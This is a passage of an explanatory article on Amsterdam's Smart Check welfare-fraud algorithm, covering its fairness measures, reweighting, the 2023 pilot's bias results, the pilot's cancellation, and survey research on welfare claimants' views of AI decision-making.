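The city chose to equalise the false positive share, so that the same proportion of each group would be wrongly investigated. This fits the decision tree for choosing a measure in the City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022). For a system that can hurt the people it selects, the handbook recommends looking at wrongful selections. If the designers are concerned about everyone in a group, whatever the actual outcome, the tree leads to the false positive share.

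But the tree leads to this measure only if the answer to an earlier question, "Do you trust the labels?", is yes. The city had already admitted that its labels were subjective. If investigators are too quick to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, some wrongful flags will count as correct, and all the measures except the first will understate the bias.

### Why the measures conflict

The figures from Lighthouse Reports imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the test data were labelled as worth investigating. This difference makes it impossible to equalise all four measures between the two groups unless the model never wrongly flags anyone.

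Take 1,000 applicants from each group. The model wrongly flags 137 Dutch people and 177 non-Dutch people. Suppose the city makes it harder to flag non-Dutch applicants until the model wrongly flags only 137 of them too. The change also removes some correct flags, say 43, so the model now flags 447 non-Dutch people instead of 530. The false positive shares are equal at 13.7%, but the other measures are not:

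- The false discovery rate for non-Dutch applicants falls to 137 out of 447, or 31%. It is still 40% for Dutch applicants, so this gap has widened from about six percentage points to nine.
- Only 403 of the non-Dutch applicants weren't worth investigating, compared with 530 of the Dutch. The false positive rates are therefore 34% (137 out of 403) and 26% (137 out of 530).

In general, if *w* is the share of a group that is worth investigating,

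false positive share = false positive rate × (1 − *w*).

When *w* differs between two groups, they can't have both equal false positive shares and equal false positive rates unless the shares and rates are all zero. An applicant who has done nothing wrong might reasonably care most about the false positive rate, which is still higher for non-Dutch people under the "fair" model in this example.

A more accurate model could narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates the problem when it compares it to a game of whack-a-mole in which reducing one kind of bias always increases another. A perfect model would wrongly flag no one, so the last three measures would be zero for both groups, but it would still flag 47% of one group and 60% of the other.

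### Reweighting the training data

The team knew that the city would cancel the project if they couldn't correct the bias. They used reweighting, which changes how much each past case counts in training. Suppose the data contain 100 applicants with a Western nationality, 40 of them investigation-worthy, and 100 with a non-Western nationality, 60 of them investigation-worthy. The team could count each investigation-worthy applicant as 1.25 cases in the Western group and 0.83 in the non-Western group, and swap those weights for the other applicants. Both groups would then be about 50% investigation-worthy in the weighted data, and the model would be less likely to treat signs of a non-Western nationality as signs of risk.

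On the test data, this made people with Western and non-Western nationalities almost equally likely to be wrongly flagged, and did the same for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

As in the worked example, the gap in false discovery rates grew. Reweighting didn't help men, and it made things worse for full-time parents, whom the first version already wrongly flagged more often than other people. The city didn't notice the effect on parents because it hadn't included parenthood in its bias analysis.

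### Officials and Hans de Zwart

By the spring of 2023, officials thought they had a process that was fairer and more transparent than caseworkers' judgement. In the public register, the city said the model treated groups more equally than caseworkers did on almost all sensitive characteristics, assessed applications better and would lead to fewer unnecessary investigations. The model was also easier to check than a caseworker's hunches, since anyone could examine its 15 inputs.

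Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate and researcher who advised the city on its AI systems, thought the project had unfixable problems. He warned, for instance, that correcting for nationality or gender separately wouldn't protect people who belong to two groups at once. In this example, there are 100 applicants in each of the four combinations, and the numbers are wrongful flags:

| | Men | Women | Total |
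|---|---|---|---|
| No migration background | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Migration background | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 30 | 30 | 60 |

The totals show no bias by gender or by migration background, but the model wrongly flags women with a migration background twice as often as other women. The city could check the four combinations of gender and background separately, but every added characteristic multiplies the number of groups. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 groups, so a pilot with 1,600 applicants would average fewer than two people per group.

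His more basic objection was that the city shouldn't use data on past behaviour to judge what citizens will do, which he considers impossible to predict. A better bias test can't resolve that objection. He told the journalists that the city had used every tool in the responsible AI toolkit and still "continued with something that is fundamentally a bad idea".

Caseworkers also judge people by patterns they have seen before, so his objection applies to them too. But different caseworkers make different mistakes, while a model repeats the same mistake for every applicant with the same characteristics.

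### The 2023 pilot

The pilot ran for a few months in spring and summer 2023, and the model scored nearly 1,600 real applications. The city's elected council, which is separate from the Participation Council, learned of the plan only in March, when officials had intended to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green council member, felt the city was informing the council instead of asking it to decide.

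Smart Check was meant to reduce investigations, but it flagged more people than caseworkers had, and it was hardly any better at finding applications that needed investigating. Its bias had also changed direction. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants. Caseworkers had also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold of 0.56 was too low, which would explain the extra flags and would have been easy to fix. It has no simple explanation for the reversed bias.

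Openresearch.amsterdam gives a more favourable account. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method in the city's final evaluation, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports gives more detail, and its figures largely match the city's internal reports. But privacy law prevented it from seeing individual records, so city staff ran its tests and returned the totals. The staff couldn't fully reproduce some of the city's earlier results.

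With so few applicants, an inconclusive bias analysis is plausible. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women, a difference of about 22%. If the model were equally likely to wrongly flag both, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. If it had wrongly flagged 160 men and 195 women, chance would produce such a gap less than one time in 20. Failing to prove discrimination doesn't prove that there was none, and de Koning said the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating.

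### Why the city stopped and what came next

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, announced in late November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot. The project had to prevent unintended discrimination, and he couldn't be certain that it did. Earlier that month, De Zwart had recommended ending it, arguing that the city hadn't shown enough benefit to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. Groot Wassink later added that other parties would rightly have criticised him for defending an algorithm with an enormous bias. Some of the team wanted another 12 months to improve the model, but the city council backed his decision in April 2024.

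The city estimated it had spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. This is less than a quarter of what it had hoped to save each year, so the cost would have been easy to justify if the system had worked. IJmker and a colleague thought the city could have used the money to hire people to talk to residents in person.

After dropping Smart Check, Amsterdam went back to having caseworkers screen applications, although the city's own analysis had found that the caseworkers were biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias in the process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

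In a 2024 draft letter to the council, the City of Amsterdam describes two protections against caseworkers' bias: a second person checks every decision on an application, and staff can take a course on working without prejudice. The second check may catch an unfair refusal, but a wrongful investigation harms the applicant before that decision, even if they eventually get the benefit. The city also says it wants to treat an application as a request for help, distinguish mistakes from deliberate abuse and reduce fines. These changes could make investigations less harmful for all applicants, whoever selects them.

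Bodaar says the city won't use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. It hasn't given up algorithms altogether. In October 2023, the City of Amsterdam (2023) told its audit office that giving them up was neither possible nor desirable, and gave the example of cars that scan number plates to check whether drivers have paid for parking.

### What benefit recipients think of AI

A council of 15 people can't show what Amsterdam's roughly 35,000 welfare recipients thought of Smart Check. The closest evidence is a survey of 3,249 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, reported in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025).

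The first two surveys asked whether a public servant or an AI system should decide a benefit claim, on a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). The AI was usually faster but wrongly rejected more people, by amounts that varied between questions. About half the participants gave their own view. The others answered as they thought a claimant or a non-claimant would, which let the researchers test how well each group understood the other.

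| | US, February 2022 | UK, September 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 987, of whom 20% claimed benefits | 1,462, of whom 48% claimed Universal Credit |
| Waiting time with a public servant | 8 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Time saved by the AI | 1 to 6 weeks | 0 to 3 weeks |
| Extra wrongful rejections by the AI | 5 to 30 percentage points | 0 to 20 percentage points |
| Extra wrongful rejections that people accepted to save a week | 2.4 points | 5 points |
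| How much less claimants favoured AI than non-claimants did | 5.9 points on the scale | 5.7 points |
| How far non-claimants overestimated claimants' support for AI | 6.4 points | 4.2 points |
| How far claimants underestimated non-claimants' support | 4.8 points | 0.9 points, not statistically significant |

In the British survey, participants earned a small bonus for accurate predictions, but non-claimants still overestimated claimants' support. Having claimed other benefits in the past or knowing a claimant made no clear difference. In a third survey, in December 2024, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI systems. Claimants and non-claimants gave similar weight to accuracy, but claimants gave about half as much weight to speed as non-claimants did.

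Dong and colleagues also told some British participants that claimants could appeal to a public servant. This had no statistically significant effect on the participants' preferences. A right of appeal may still be worth having, since it can protect people even if it doesn't make them like the system more.

The gap of about six points on a 100-point scale is small, and it doesn't suggest that most claimants would share the Participation Council's complete opposition. *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), the Max Planck Society's summary of the research, opens with the Amsterdam example, but Smart Check differed from the systems in the surveys. It only selected applications for people to investigate, and the city expected it to be more accurate than caseworkers, whereas the AI in the first two surveys was never more accurate than a public servant.

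The finding about predictions is more relevant to Amsterdam. Officials who have never depended on welfare may sincerely try to imagine what recipients want and still get it wrong, so they need to ask them. Amsterdam did this through its Participation Council, but abolished the council in 2024.

### Was this responsible AI working or failing?

If responsible AI means preventing harm, there is a good case that it worked in Amsterdam. The city set a condition for the system, tested the system, and stopped when it couldn't show that the condition was met. By then the model had scored about 1,600 applications, whereas the childcare scandal had gone on for six years. The city also gave journalists several versions of the model, including the one with the worst results.

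However, the condition was nearly impossible to meet. No pilot of that size could prove with certainty that the algorithm didn't discriminate, and caseworkers don't have to prove this about themselves. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called the cancellation "a decision to go back to the analog process", with its own biases. One possible answer is that a city should be more careful about introducing a new source of unfairness than about keeping an old one, but it should still correct the caseworkers' biases.

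On the values-led reading, the process failed for most of its duration. The Participation Council advised against the system, but the city used that advice to improve it. The city cancelled the system 20 months later, mainly because of the bias results. If the pilot had found equal shares of wrongful flags across groups, the city would probably have kept Smart Check without settling whether it should build such a system. IJmker said that questions such as what kind of profiling is justified are ones "you cannot put into a checkbox".

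Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology, reached a related conclusion in a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. In *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, an article in the university magazine Cursor, she explains that fairness measures can show how large a difference is but not whether it is justified. She thinks a well-made fraud detection system should be possible in some cases, but that developing and running one properly is so expensive that preventing fraud might be better.

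De Zwart suggested that the city could instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. It would raise some of the same privacy concerns and would also make mistakes, but a person it wrongly selected might get an unnecessary letter rather than a visit from an investigator. Under the city's handbook, the team would then have to check mainly for people the algorithm had missed.
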